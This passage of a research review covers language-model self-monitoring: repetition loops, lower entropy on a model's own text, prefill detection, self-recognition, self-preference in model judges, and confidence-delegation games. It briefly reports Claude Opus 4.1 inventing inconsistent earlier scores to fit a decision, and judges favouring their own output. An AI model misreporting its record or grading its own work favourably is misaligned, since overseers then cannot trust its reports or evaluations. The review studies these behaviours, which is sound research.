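The constant *r* is the average score in normal reasoning. A single suspicious sentence adds little to the total, but a long run of them pushes it above a threshold and sets off an alarm. In the eight models tested, this method detected 64–76% of loops before the repetition began, typically about 40 sentences ahead. It also raised a false alarm in 24–34% of replies that didn't loop. The network therefore contains some early information about an approaching loop, much as the small Qwen model's internal numbers contained information about its errors. The classifier doesn't show that the model uses this information.

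### How copying feeds on itself

The best-known explanation of why loops continue involves induction heads, which continue patterns that have already appeared in the text. They are part of attention, the mechanism by which each layer draws on earlier tokens, which is made up of many units called heads. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head finds what followed the first "A" and makes "B" more likely. This is useful for repeating a character's surname after her first name, for example.

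The tendency to continue earlier patterns can also keep a loop going. Suppose a list of films set in Lisbon contains the same title twice. After the second copy, the model can repeat the text that followed the first, which leads to the title again. A third copy makes the pattern stronger. Duan and colleagues found a similar process in their models' attention as a whole, which went mainly to the very beginning of the text and to the most recent tokens. In a loop, those recent tokens are all repetition.

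Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, tested how much these heads contribute. To identify them, they gave a model a sequence with a pattern to copy, and then the same sequence with the crucial token replaced by a random one. They restored one head's activity at a time from the intact sequence and measured how much of the right token's score came back:

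importance = (score after restoring the head − score with the random token) / (score with the intact sequence − score with the random token)

Wang and colleagues classified the top 2% of heads as induction heads, then asked models to repeat a word between 2 and 512 times. With common words, the models tended to continue well past the requested number, and the excess grew suddenly as the requested number rose. They report that induction heads come to dominate the output during this repetition and crowd out the influence of other heads.

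However, the models had been asked to repeat, so the heads responsible for copying would naturally be active. The largest model had only 9 billion parameters, and the argument that the heads' dominance reinforces itself is informal. Induction heads also copy particular tokens, so they better explain why a loop persists than how a statement loop starts, when the sentences still differ in wording.

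In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for features that cause repetition. Features are patterns in a network's internal numbers that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They amplified features one at a time in three small models and labelled those that produced very repetitive text "repetition features". Since these features were chosen because amplifying them causes repetition, the more informative result is that suppressing them reduced repetition, apparently without making the models worse at other things.

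*Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (2026) proposes a more general account, in which a model's internal state can become confined, as it writes, to a small region of the states it could reach. Loops would be an extreme case of this, and a gradual loss of variety over a long text a milder one. The proposed remedy weakens the directions in the network's stored intermediate results that reinforce themselves most strongly. The account doesn't explain why ten separate conversations produce the same story.

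### What the model has to go on

In a loop, the model follows its earlier text too closely, and the loop continues through the same copying that keeps its writing consistent. A model that detected the repetition and changed its output in response would escape, so it is reasonable to ask whether self-monitoring has failed.

The same question makes little sense for the ten lighthouse stories, because the model writes each one without access to the others. If one ending has a probability of 0.78, about eight of the ten readers will get it, however carefully the model checks each story as it writes. But when a user asks for another joke in the same conversation, the model can take its previous joke into account.

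Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested what happens when a program supplies the missing information. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories and calculated the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories shared a name, which was ordinarily 7.3%. Banning the most overused names didn't solve the problem, because the models overused other names instead. In the most successful method, the model wrote a story with blanks for the names and then proposed several sets of names, and a program chose one set using a running count of names in earlier stories. This reduced the chance of a shared name to 0.4%.

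The blanks and the proposals alone cut repetition by 89%, and adding the count brought the reduction to 95%. The count could detect a new favourite as it emerged because the program carried information from one story to the next, which the model could not do.

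## How a model's output changes when it reads its own words

G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models have lower entropy when the reply so far is their own writing than when it is another model's, even when the two sound much alike. Lower entropy means that the model spreads its probability less widely over possible next tokens.

Five post-trained models had ordinary conversations on 30 topics with a small Qwen model that played the user. Each model's next-token predictions had much lower entropy on its own turns than on the user's. For Llama 3.1 70B, median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own replies, which means the next token was nearly certain, and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages, which is equivalent to almost six equally likely options. However, web pages differ from chatbot replies in many ways, and the user's turns differed from the assistant's in both role and author, so neither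 comparison isolates the effect of a model reading its own words.

### Five models read one another's replies

For a fairer comparison, G. and Lindsey kept the questions the same and varied only which model wrote the answers. Five models from different developers, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, each answered 20 questions, such as how airplanes stay in the sky and what causes earthquakes. Each model then processed all five sets of answers without generating any new text, and the researchers calculated the average entropy of its next-token probabilities.

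Each of the five models had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers had just been blander than the others, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on Llama's. If each model had been equally likely to have its lowest entropy on any of the five sets of answers, the chance of all five having it on their own would have been 1 in 3,125.

Llama also processed the answers in three formats: as the assistant's turn, as the user's turn and as plain text without role markers. Entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and placing them in the assistant's turn lowered it further. For the base version of Llama, neither the author nor the format made much difference. But the post-trained Llama had written those answers, so the base model was not tested on its own writing.

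The effect also appears when a model writes in a voice other than its usual one. When the researchers told all five models to write and read as pirates, and then as scientists, each still had its lowest entropy on its own text. Llama also wrote under eight personas and read each text under all eight. Its entropy tended to be lowest when the writing and reading personas matched, and was lowest of all when both were the default assistant.

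### Model size and stages of training

Models with about 2 billion parameters had roughly the same entropy on their own text as on other models' text, or slightly higher. Larger models had lower entropy on their own text, and the gap grew with size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion parameters. A gap of 0.4 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 1.5 times as many equally likely options when reading other models' text. The trend is based on eleven models, two or three in each size class. The paper's abstract describes entropy as three to four times lower on a model's own text "across model families and size classes", which doesn't fit the result for the smallest models.

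G. and Lindsey tested the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 after each stage of training to find out when the effect appears. They compared its entropy on its own answers with its entropy on answers from the five models above.

| After this stage | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text in the user's turn or without markers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference | No clear difference |
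| Demonstrations | Lower entropy | Higher entropy |
| Preference pairs | Lower entropy | Lower entropy |
| Reinforcement learning | Lower, by a wider margin | Lower, by a wider margin |

It is surprising that the effect appears after training on demonstrations, since Olmo had not yet trained on its own output. One possible explanation from G. and Lindsey is that post-training usually adjusts the model only on the assistant's turns, which makes it more confident there. Confident predictions lead to fewer surprising tokens, which could lower the model's entropy further. They also suggest that how developers select the training examples may matter.

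No other model read Olmo's answers, which weakens the comparison between stages. Post-training makes a model's answers more alike, so Olmo's later answers may have become easier for any model to predict. That can't be the whole explanation, since after the demonstrations the same answers had relatively low entropy in the assistant's turn and relatively high entropy elsewhere. The base model's own answers, by contrast, were probably more varied than the five assistants' polished ones, which could have hidden an advantage for its own writing.

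### How a surprising token changes the next prediction

G. and Lindsey propose that a model tracks how unlikely the last token was under its predictions, and becomes less certain after an unlikely one. If so, the model's entropy should stay low when it reads its own text, because those tokens were sampled from its own predictions. Another author's text will usually contain more tokens to which the model assigned low probability.

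Even a base model reacts this way to some extent. When the base version of Llama wrote at a temperature of 1, its entropy stayed about level, but at lower temperatures, which favour likely tokens, it fell as the text went on.

A more controlled experiment changed one token at a time. The researchers gave a model a fixed text and recorded the entropy *H* of its next-token prediction. They then added one token, which could be anything from the model's first choice to an unlikely option, and recorded its surprise *S* and the new entropy *H*′. The results roughly followed a straight line:

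(*H*′ − *H*)/*H* ≈ *a* × (*S* − *H*)/*H* + β

The left side is the proportional change in entropy. On the right, (*S* − *H*)/*H* is the proportion by which the token's surprise, *S*, exceeded the entropy, *H*, which is the average surprise. The coefficient *a* is the model's sensitivity to this excess, and β is the proportional change in entropy after a token whose surprise equals the entropy.

The sensitivity *a* was similar for the base model reading web text, the post-trained model reading web text and the post-trained model at the start of a chat reply. For web text, β was close to zero in both models, but in the chat it was strongly negative. To see what this means, suppose that *a* is 0.2 everywhere, β is −0.3 in the chat and zero for web text, and the entropy starts at 1 nat:

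| Surprise of the added token | New entropy in the chat | New entropy in web text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat, as expected | 0.7 nats | 1.0 nats |
| 3 nats | 1.1 nats | 1.4 nats |

So the reaction to surprise was already present before post-training. Post-training seems to add a tendency for entropy to fall in a chat even if the token is no more predictable than usual. But every chat text in the experiment ended just before the reply, and the first word of a reply may strongly constrain what follows. A negative β could therefore reflect the position in the conversation. Repeating the test halfway through a reply would help to separate the effect of that position from the effect of being in a chat.

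G. and Lindsey then changed Llama's internal representation of surprise directly. To do this, they grouped the model's internal states by how surprising the latest token had been and averaged each group. Shifting the model's state towards the average for surprising tokens raised its output entropy, and shifting it towards the average for unsurprising ones lowered it. This is good evidence that the representation affects the output, although they don't claim that it accounts for the whole difference between a model's own text and other text.

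Llama also had an internal representation of its own uncertainty, measured as entropy, but this representation seemed to have almost no effect on that uncertainty. In chats, shifting the internal state across a range that corresponded to 0.93 nats of entropy changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats.

None of this requires the model to have a concept of itself, since the same words from a person would lower the entropy just as much. The effect depends on the text resembling what the model would write.

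The network may also represent more than surprise. In another test, G. and Lindsey kept the conversation format the same but replaced the assistant's turns with text from a small Qwen model. Llama then represented surprise and entropy along almost completely different internal directions. This could mean that the network separately encodes whether a text is its own, but text from a much smaller model may also differ in quality and style.

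### "Haggis is"

Post-trained models also seem to settle on a topic early. G. and Lindsey gave the base and post-trained versions of Llama eight open-ended prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and collected 50 replies to each prompt from each version. For every prompt, the post-trained model's most common topic appeared more often, and its replies covered fewer topics overall. This is another case of diversity loss. It shows that the topic is predictable, but doesn't by itself show that the model chooses one before it writes the first word.

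To look for such a commitment, the researchers paired each open prompt, such as "Think of a food...", with a specific one, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". They used the first few words of the model's reply to the specific prompt, "Haggis is", as a prefill for both. The model would have started its reply to the specific prompt this way anyway, but it would probably have chosen a different food for the open one. They sampled ten continuations for each case and measured the average entropy from the 6th to the 300th token.

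The paper is inconsistent about which prompt led to higher entropy in the post-trained model. One sentence in the text gives the specific prompt, where the prefill fits, but the figure caption gives the open prompt for all eight topics. The section heading, abstract and discussion match the caption, so the sentence is almost certainly a mistake. A prefill that goes against the model's likely topic therefore appears to raise its entropy. The pattern was reversed in the base model, perhaps because "Haggis is" narrows a choice that would otherwise be wide open.

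The prefill's wording, as well as its topic, may make it unexpected. "Haggis is" is a slightly odd way to answer a request to think of a food, because it doesn't first say which food was chosen. In one published transcript, Llama responds to a similar request about physics by first naming the concept it has chosen. A useful control would be a prefill in the same form about the food the model chooses most often, such as "Pizza is" if that food were pizza. The entropy should stay low if the topic matters, but rise if the wording does.

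### Asking the model who started its reply

A model may react to a prefill without being able to report it. To test whether Llama could report prefills, G. and Lindsey told it there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply. Llama had to answer the question, analyse its answer and finish with a verdict. For five topics on which short prefills reliably triggered detection, it gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

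After Llama had answered "Think of a food" with the prefill "Haggis is", the researchers replaced the network's stored intermediate results for the user's prompt with those for "Describe haggis", leaving the reply unchanged. When the model then judged whether the reply was prefilled, the probability of "prefilled" dropped to 0.16 for one topic and below 0.01 for the other four.

The swap also worked in reverse. When Llama had named a food without a prefill and the researchers again swapped in the results for "Describe haggis", it reported a prefill that had never happened. They could produce this false report for all eight topics, though not always with the swap at the same point. A swap could change the verdict even after Llama had finished its answer, just before it began its analysis. Llama therefore seems to compare the prompt with the reply only when it has to report on the reply.

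This stated recognition appears to use a different route from the entropy effect. The researchers split the swap's influence into a part along the internal directions they had found for surprise and entropy, and a remainder. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the remainder reproduced the full effect. Information about surprise could be stored in a form that these directions missed, but the separation is fairly convincing for this task.

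It is less clear whether Llama compares its reply with an earlier intention, as G. and Lindsey suggest it does. The stored results for "Describe haggis" include the user's request as well as any plan to write about haggis. After the swap, a reply about pizza answers the wrong question, so Llama may report a prefill simply because the reply doesn't fit the request. A better test would swap the stored results of two open-ended prompts that usually lead to different foods, because either food would be a suitable answer to both prompts.

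Llama's explanations don't help much in working out how it reaches its verdicts. In one transcript, it correctly reported a prefill and said that the first sentence was more poetic than its usual tone, but its instructions had suggested looking for unusual phrasing and changes in style. The swaps also changed the verdict without changing a word of the reply, so style can't have been the deciding factor there.

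Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check, in which models compare what they have written with their earlier internal activity. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that some newer models can also tell, with varying success, when someone else has supplied part of their earlier output.

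### Recognising one's own writing

Earlier studies mostly asked models directly whether they had written a text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed models two summaries of the same news article and asked which was theirs. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were right more than 90% of the time.

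Some of this success may come from superficial differences. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) report in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* that a small Llama 3 model at first picked out its own text well, partly because its texts were longer. When they trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model could still tell its writing from people's but had much more trouble telling it from other models'. It may have recognised the way chatbots write rather than its own style in particular. The base model mostly failed even when the other text was written by a person.

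Models can also answer direct questions about authorship wrongly for reasons that have little to do with style. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten models, including GPT-5, a list of all ten and asked which had written each text. The models were right 10–11% of the time, about the same as guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, and most models never named themselves. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that the writer could not be GPT-5 because GPT-5 had not been released yet. A model with outdated information about which models exist could fail this test even if it recognised its own style.

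A network may also contain information about authorship that doesn't affect its answers. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave three models with about 8 billion parameters one text at a time and asked whether they had written it. The models' average accuracy ranged from 39% to 49%. The researchers then used labelled examples to find patterns in the models' internal states that distinguished their own texts from others, and adjusted the states to match the author these patterns indicated. Accuracy rose to between 66% and 88%. The internal states therefore differed by author, but the researchers' method, not the models, connected this difference to the idea of "my own text".

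### Preferring one's own writing

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, so it matters whether a model favours its own. Panickssery and colleagues found that models better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. They argued that recognition probably causes the preference, but acknowledged that a correlation can't prove this.

A simpler possibility is that models favour text that is familiar to them. Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, *e* raised to the model's average surprise per token, which is lower for more familiar text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared models' choices between two replies with people's choices. When people preferred GPT-4's reply, GPT-4 also chose it 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other model's reply, GPT-4 chose that one only 42.5%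 of the time. Most of the open models tested favoured low-perplexity replies more than people did, whether or not the models had written them. But the researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the strongest bias toward its own replies.

Llama could recognise its own text in Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments, but perplexity did not explain how. In one collection, choosing the text with lower perplexity would have distinguished Llama's text from a human's in 99% of pairs, yet Llama's answers hardly followed perplexity. The researchers found a direction in the model's internal states that they could strengthen to make it claim nearly any text as its own, or reverse to make it deny authorship. The texts that activated this direction most were cheerful and conversational, so it may partly represent what a typical assistant sounds like.

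G. and Lindsey suggest that the two results are compatible if familiarity affects a model's probabilities through one route and its statements about authorship through another. Their experiment with swapped prompts supports this, but it tested Llama's ability to detect a prefill, not to recognise or judge finished texts. Comparing perplexity, stated authorship and preference in the same model would test the idea more directly.

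Familiarity also can't explain all self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that models change the score they give the same text when it is labelled as their own or someone else's. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that were all highly familiar to the judge. Self-preference still measured 1.48 on programming problems, where 1 means no preference, but only 1.03 on health questions. The preference was stronger when the judge correctly identified its own output.

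In some settings, a model's preference for its own writing is too small to detect. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by the same five models. To separate self-preference from a general liking for model-written text, the analysis adjusted for how attractive each author's text was to all the judges and how much each judge favoured model-written text overall. After these adjustments, a judge's own text had an advantage of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). The experiment would very probably have detected an advantage of five points. All five models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to human ones far more often than people did, so their shared taste mattered much more than whether a judge had written the text itself.

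### Style as a rival explanation

Newer models are much better at identifying both their own writing and that of others. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked which AI model had written it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This makes it hard to treat self-recognition as a special ability, because a model that can recognise several companies' styles may recognise its own in the same way.

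The models named the right company for at most 35% of the texts from eight other companies. They usually mistook Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude. Desai and colleagues suggest that such mistakes may come from distillation, or training one model on another's output. Style also seems to matter when a model looks for changes to its own stories. Zhu, Bassman and colleagues found in *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* that six models located the altered passage more often than chance, but their success depended heavily on which model had made the change.

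The lower entropy on a model's own text could have the same explanation. Post-training makes a model very familiar with one way of writing, so other text in that style should also contain few surprises. The pirate experiment shows that the familiar style can't just be the default assistant's voice, but each model may have its own way of writing as a pirate. G. and Lindsey themselves list style as one of several cues that models may use.

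Their evidence also comes mostly from older open models answering simple questions, and they tested the proposed mechanism only on Llama 3.1 70B. An agent reads its own words mixed with web pages, files and the output of other programs. Nobody knows whether its entropy rises and falls with each change of source or whether the outside text weakens the effect overall.

Researchers could use distillation to test the explanation based on style. They would train a second model on Llama's replies until the two wrote very similarly, then have Llama read both models' answers to new questions. If Llama's entropy were equally low on both, a familiar style would be enough to explain the effect. If it were still lower on Llama's own answers, researchers would then need to find out what the second model had failed to copy.

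## Tests in which a model must act on its own confidence

G. and Lindsey found that Llama's network represents its own uncertainty, but that changing this representation barely changed how uncertain Llama was. The representation could still be useful if Llama used it to decide whether to answer a question or leave it to someone else.

A model can express doubt on request whether or not anything in the network tracks its chance of being right, so asking it how sure it is doesn't show whether it monitors its own uncertainty. Psychologists who study animals can't ask their subjects, so they give the animal a reason to reveal its uncertainty. In one kind of experiment, an animal takes a test of memory or perception and can skip trials. If it skips mostly the trials it would have failed, it seems to be monitoring its own uncertainty. In another, it picks a tool or stores food for later, which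 suggests some expectation of what it will do.

Ackerman turned both ideas into games for language models. The model earns nothing for describing its confidence, only for choosing well.

### Calibration and sensitivity

A model that has to choose which questions to skip needs confidence that is sensitive (higher for right answers than for wrong ones), not just calibrated. Suppose three models each get 60 of 100 questions right and can hand any question to a teammate who is right half the time. Each hands over a question if its confidence in its own answer is below 50%.

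| Model | Stated confidence | Right answers | Team's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all 100 questions | 60 | 60 |
| B | 90% on 50 questions, 30% on the other 50 | 45 and 15 | 70 |
| C | 95% on 50 questions, 85% on the other 50 | 45 and 15 | 60 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity, so its confidence doesn't help it choose which questions to hand over. Model B is both calibrated and sensitive. Model C separates its right and wrong answers as well as B does, but it is so overconfident that it never hands anything over. Someone who knew how overconfident C was could correct for it by treating a stated confidence of 85% as 30%, but no such correction would help A.

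A model's sensitivity tends to depend on how good it is at the task, which makes it difficult to compare models. Psychologists deal with this by comparing meta-d′ with d′, which measures how well someone tells two alternatives apart. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) defines meta-d′ as the d′ one would expect from the confidence ratings alone if an ideal observer had produced them. The ratio meta-d′/d′ is 1 if the ratings reflect all the information behind the answers, and less than 1 if they reflect only some of it.

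Research on language models began with calibration. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that models could give well-calibrated scores to their answers to multiple-choice questions, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Post-training with human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because such training rewards confident replies. Models mostly overstate their confidence when they have to put it into words.

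How researchers ask for confidence also affects the result. *Rescaling confidence* (Liu et al., 2026) found that when models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, three numbers made up more than 75% of the ratings. A scale from 0 to 20 gave better results. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was about 0.62 to 0.92 for stated confidence, compared with 0.85 to 1.05 in another study that used token probabilities. The two studies tested different models, but the difference suggests that models have some information about their likely errors that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

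### Handing a question to a teammate

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, the model either answers a question or hands it to a teammate, and the aim is for the team to get as many right as possible. The prompt begins with a record of 50 earlier questions, which shows how often the teammate was right and lists the model's answers without marking them right or wrong. The model therefore has evidence about the teammate's ability but has to judge its own.

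Ackerman used 447 questions from GPQA, a collection of difficult science questions that require reasoning, and 500 from SimpleQA, a collection of obscure factual ones. He used both sets in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. He tested about 17 models from six companies, released between February 2024 and August 2025. He first had each model answer all the questions outside the game.

These baseline answers let him check whether a model handed over the questions it would have got wrong. But a model could also do this by handing over questions that look hard, such as long ones full of symbols, without monitoring itself. Ackerman therefore calculated a partial correlation between the model's decisions and its baseline results, controlling for the question's subject, its length, its proportion of non-letter characters, and either the type of answer it required or how difficult people had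 rated it. For models that return token probabilities, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

Many models still showed a statistically significant correlation, though few did on all four sets of questions. Newer models tended to do better, but the highest correlation was only 0.3. Suppose a model would get half the questions right and hands over half. Without the controls, a correlation of 0.3 would mean that it keeps 65% of the questions it would get right and hands over 65% of those it would get wrong. Deciding at random would give 50% for both.

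Whether a model answered a question correctly at baseline is a rough guide to its confidence, since it can guess correctly or be confidently wrong. For some models, Ackerman could instead use the entropy of the baseline probabilities over the answer options. Most of these models were more likely to hand over a question when that entropy was high, and the strongest correlation was nearly 0.5.

This result could arise without monitoring. In the multiple-choice game, the model replies with a single letter, which either selects an answer or hands the question over. If no answer has a high probability, the letter for handing over can be the most probable simply because the others are low. Ackerman tested this explanation by having several models first decide whether to answer, then showing them the question again if they had chosen to answer. The correlation weakened but generally remained, so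 this explanation accounts for at most part of it.

### Poor use of the signal

The models also relied on misleading features of the questions. Nearly 30% of the features that predicted handing over a question were associated with better baseline results. For example, several models were more likely to hand over questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

Other problems had little to do with uncertainty. Some models, especially OpenAI's, tended not to hand over questions, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes made up its earlier score, giving it as 11 out of 50 in one reply and 32 in others, apparently to fit the decision it was about to make. Models also changed their answers between the baseline test and the game on up to about 30% of the questions they kept.

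If a model knows its strengths well enough, the team should do better than either player alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved this, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 points on the short-answer factual ones. In most cases the team did substantially worse than its better player would have done alone.

Even so, the game seems to be a better test than asking models how confident they are. Ackerman also had models state their confidence in multiple-choice format. Compared with their decisions in the game, these statements generally followed the visible features of the questions more closely and the models' baseline entropy less closely. Decisions in a simpler game, in which models could skip a question but had no teammate, were also more closely tied to general difficulty.

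### Hard for this model or hard for every model

Ackerman's controls don't account for questions that are hard for language models in general, regardless of how hard people find them. A model could have learned from its training text what sorts of questions chatbots get wrong, and could then hand over the right questions without any information specific to itself.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, give reasons to take this possibility seriously. They asked 20 models a yes-or-no question: could they answer each item in six collections of questions, ranging from general knowledge to scientific programming? On the factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes.

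Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs. If the models' confidence reflects their own abilities, Claude should do better than Gemini on questions that Claude predicts it can answer and Gemini predicts it can't. Such differences in confidence hardly ever mattered, and the more confident model's small advantage disappeared after they adjusted for some models being better overall. Claude's confidence matched Gemini's results about as well as its own.

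This is strong evidence that the models' stated confidence contains little information specific to each model. It is weaker evidence about what information the models can use, because Ackerman found that stated confidence does not reflect some of what affects their choices. Moran and Whiting also found signs of unused information. On three of the six collections, a simple classifier using surface features of a model's reasoning about its confidence predicted success at least as well as the model's own yes-or-no answer.

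Researchers could help settle the question by combining the two methods, adding other models' baseline results as a control in the Delegate Game. If a model's decisions then no longer correlated with its own results, general knowledge of what language models find hard would be enough to explain the original correlation.

### Avoiding an answer it cannot see

In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, the model sees a question from the baseline test again, without its earlier answer. The prompt says that the answer was wrong, which is not always true, and asks for a different one. To do well, the model has to work out what it would have said and then choose something else.

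Models change some answers just because the prompt is worded differently. To measure this, Ackerman also told them that their response had been "lost in transmission" and asked them to choose again. If *c* is the proportion of answers that changed in the game and *n* the proportion that changed after the neutral message, the score is

(*c* − *n*)/(1 − *n*)

A model that changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 60% in the game scores 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. A perfect score is 1. Many models scored above zero, but the best made only about half of the changes they should have.

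A model could also raise its score without predicting its own answer, by guessing at random, choosing an implausible option or becoming more erratic. Ackerman checked for signs of each strategy in the models that return token probabilities. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results that none of these strategies could explain on either set of multiple-choice questions. The most telling sign was which option a model chose when it changed its answer. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report, shows that when GPT-4.1 changed its answer, it switched to its original second choice 57% of the time on science questions and 71% on factual ones. Picking one of the other three options at random would give about 33%.

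Ackerman's checks don't rule out the explanation that the model treats being told an earlier answer was wrong as evidence about the question itself. If B seems the most likely answer, most respondents would have chosen it, so a message that the earlier answer was wrong makes B less likely and the second choice more attractive. The model could reason this way without considering what it would have said.

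This explanation fits another of Ackerman's results better than self-prediction does. Models changed their answers more often when they had been unsure at baseline, as one would expect if they were weighing the message against their own view of the question. If they were predicting their own answers, they should have been most reliable at avoiding the answers they were surest of, because those should be the easiest to predict. For a fairer comparison, the message could tell the model that another student had given the wrong answer. If GPT-4.1 moved to its second choice just as often, the game would not be measuring self-prediction.

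### Predicting one's own words and choices

Felix Binder and colleagues tested self-prediction more directly in 2024. Models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did so better than outside observers could. This was evidence for privileged access, but only in models given this training.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for the same advantage without such training. They built a test called Introspect-Bench around the policy π(*a*|*s*), the probability that a model writes the word *a* after the text *s*. They call a model *f*-introspective if it can directly and accurately report *f*, some property of what the policy would produce, such as the second word of the reply. The model is not allowed to reason first, because it could then write out the reply and read off the answer. They set aside reports about a network's internal activations, which require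 different experiments.

The benchmark has 796 items in four tasks:

- The model predicts which word will come at a given place in its reply.
- The model predicts how it will resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it at length.
- The model identifies which of several similar prompts led to a reply it wrote.
- The model writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

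The main test was whether models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. Naphade and colleagues report that they generally did, with a probability of 0.021 that chance alone would produce such a difference. Their published scores make the advantage look modest. They list a row for self-prediction next to rows for ten individual models, which seem to show how well each predicted the others, although the paper doesn't explain this clearly. On that reading, the averages are as follows:

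| Task | Predicting itself | Predicting other models |
|---|---|---|
| Word in the reply | 55% | 52% |
| Choice in a dilemma | 69% | 62% |
| Prompt behind a reply | 39% | 43% |
| Secret word from clues | 94% | 95% |

Any advantage therefore seems to come from the first two tasks. A model could have an advantage at predicting words without representing anything about itself. When asked for the first word of its reply, it can produce the word it would have written anyway. This meets the benchmark's definition, which requires a direct and accurate answer but no self-monitoring.

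The dilemmas provide better evidence, because Naphade and colleagues used Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare a model's immediate choice, its choice after reasoning, and its prediction, made without reasoning, of what it would choose after reasoning. GPT-5.2's prediction was much closer to its reasoned choice than its immediate choice was, so the model had not just reported its first reaction.

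However, this measure heavily penalises confident mistakes, so a cautious prediction can score well without any self-knowledge. Suppose a model's reasoned probabilities are 60% for one option and 40% for the other, while its immediate answer gives 95% and 5%. The divergence between the reasoned probabilities and the immediate answer is 0.56, but it falls to 0.02 if the prediction is simply 50% for each option. GPT-5.2 may have done better partly because asking it to predict made its probabilities less extreme. Having a different model predict GPT-5.2's choices, with the same wording, would show how much of the improvement depends on knowledge of GPT-5.2.

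### Attention that spreads out

Naphade and colleagues looked for a mechanism in the smaller open model Qwen3-32B. They decoded each layer's activations into a provisional choice between the two options, and compared the model's immediate answers with its predictions of its own reasoned choice. In their example, the two diverged at layer 60. Attention in that layer was spread more widely over the text when the model was predicting, and more concentrated on the final token when it answered immediately. Across the dilemmas, the entropy of the attention was on average 0.53 higher for predictions than for immediate answers. They call this attention diffusion and suggest that it lets more of the dilemma influence the model's choice, as a reasoning trace would.

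They also replaced the attention pattern for an immediate answer with the pattern for a prediction. This produced 23.9% of the shift in the model's choice, so the pattern has some causal effect, but most of the shift must have other causes. The effect may not be specific to introspection, because the instruction to predict is longer and mentions detailed reasoning. A prompt of similar length about what a careful stranger would decide might spread out the attention just as much.

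Another experiment, by Naphade and colleagues, examined how models could learn to predict their own answers. They trained Qwen3-8B to use arbitrary words as the first or second word of its answers to 500 questions. Afterwards, the model was also better at predicting its first or second word, although it had not been trained to do so. The researchers take this as an explanation of how introspection arises. But the model could choose only from the 50 words used in training. It may have produced the right word because it had learned to associate that word with the question, which again would not require any monitoring.

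### Reasoning models

Better reasoning doesn't reliably make a model's confidence more informative, even though a reasoning trace gives the model more opportunity to check itself. Liu and colleagues describe a January 2026 study by Sha and colleagues in which long reasoning traces made models more accurate but less able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Training smaller models on larger models' traces also reduced this ability, and in some model families the smallest reasoning model was the best at it. All the tasks involved manipulating digits, so the results may not apply to other kinds of reasoning.

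Less specialised tests also show that more able models do not always have higher sensitivity. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) ranked 20 models by accuracy and by sensitivity, and found that the two rankings were roughly reversed. GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy and ninth for sensitivity, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked 13th for accuracy and second for sensitivity. Barkan and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that reasoning models were no better than others at predicting whether they would succeed at a task.

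A reasoning model's confidence before it starts work is hard to measure. In Moran and Whiting's study, confidence contained little information about a particular model. The one apparent exception, mathematics, came entirely from comparisons between reasoning and non-reasoning models. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models tried to solve it in their traces and then reported how it had gone. Their answers therefore don't show that they could estimate their chances beforehand.

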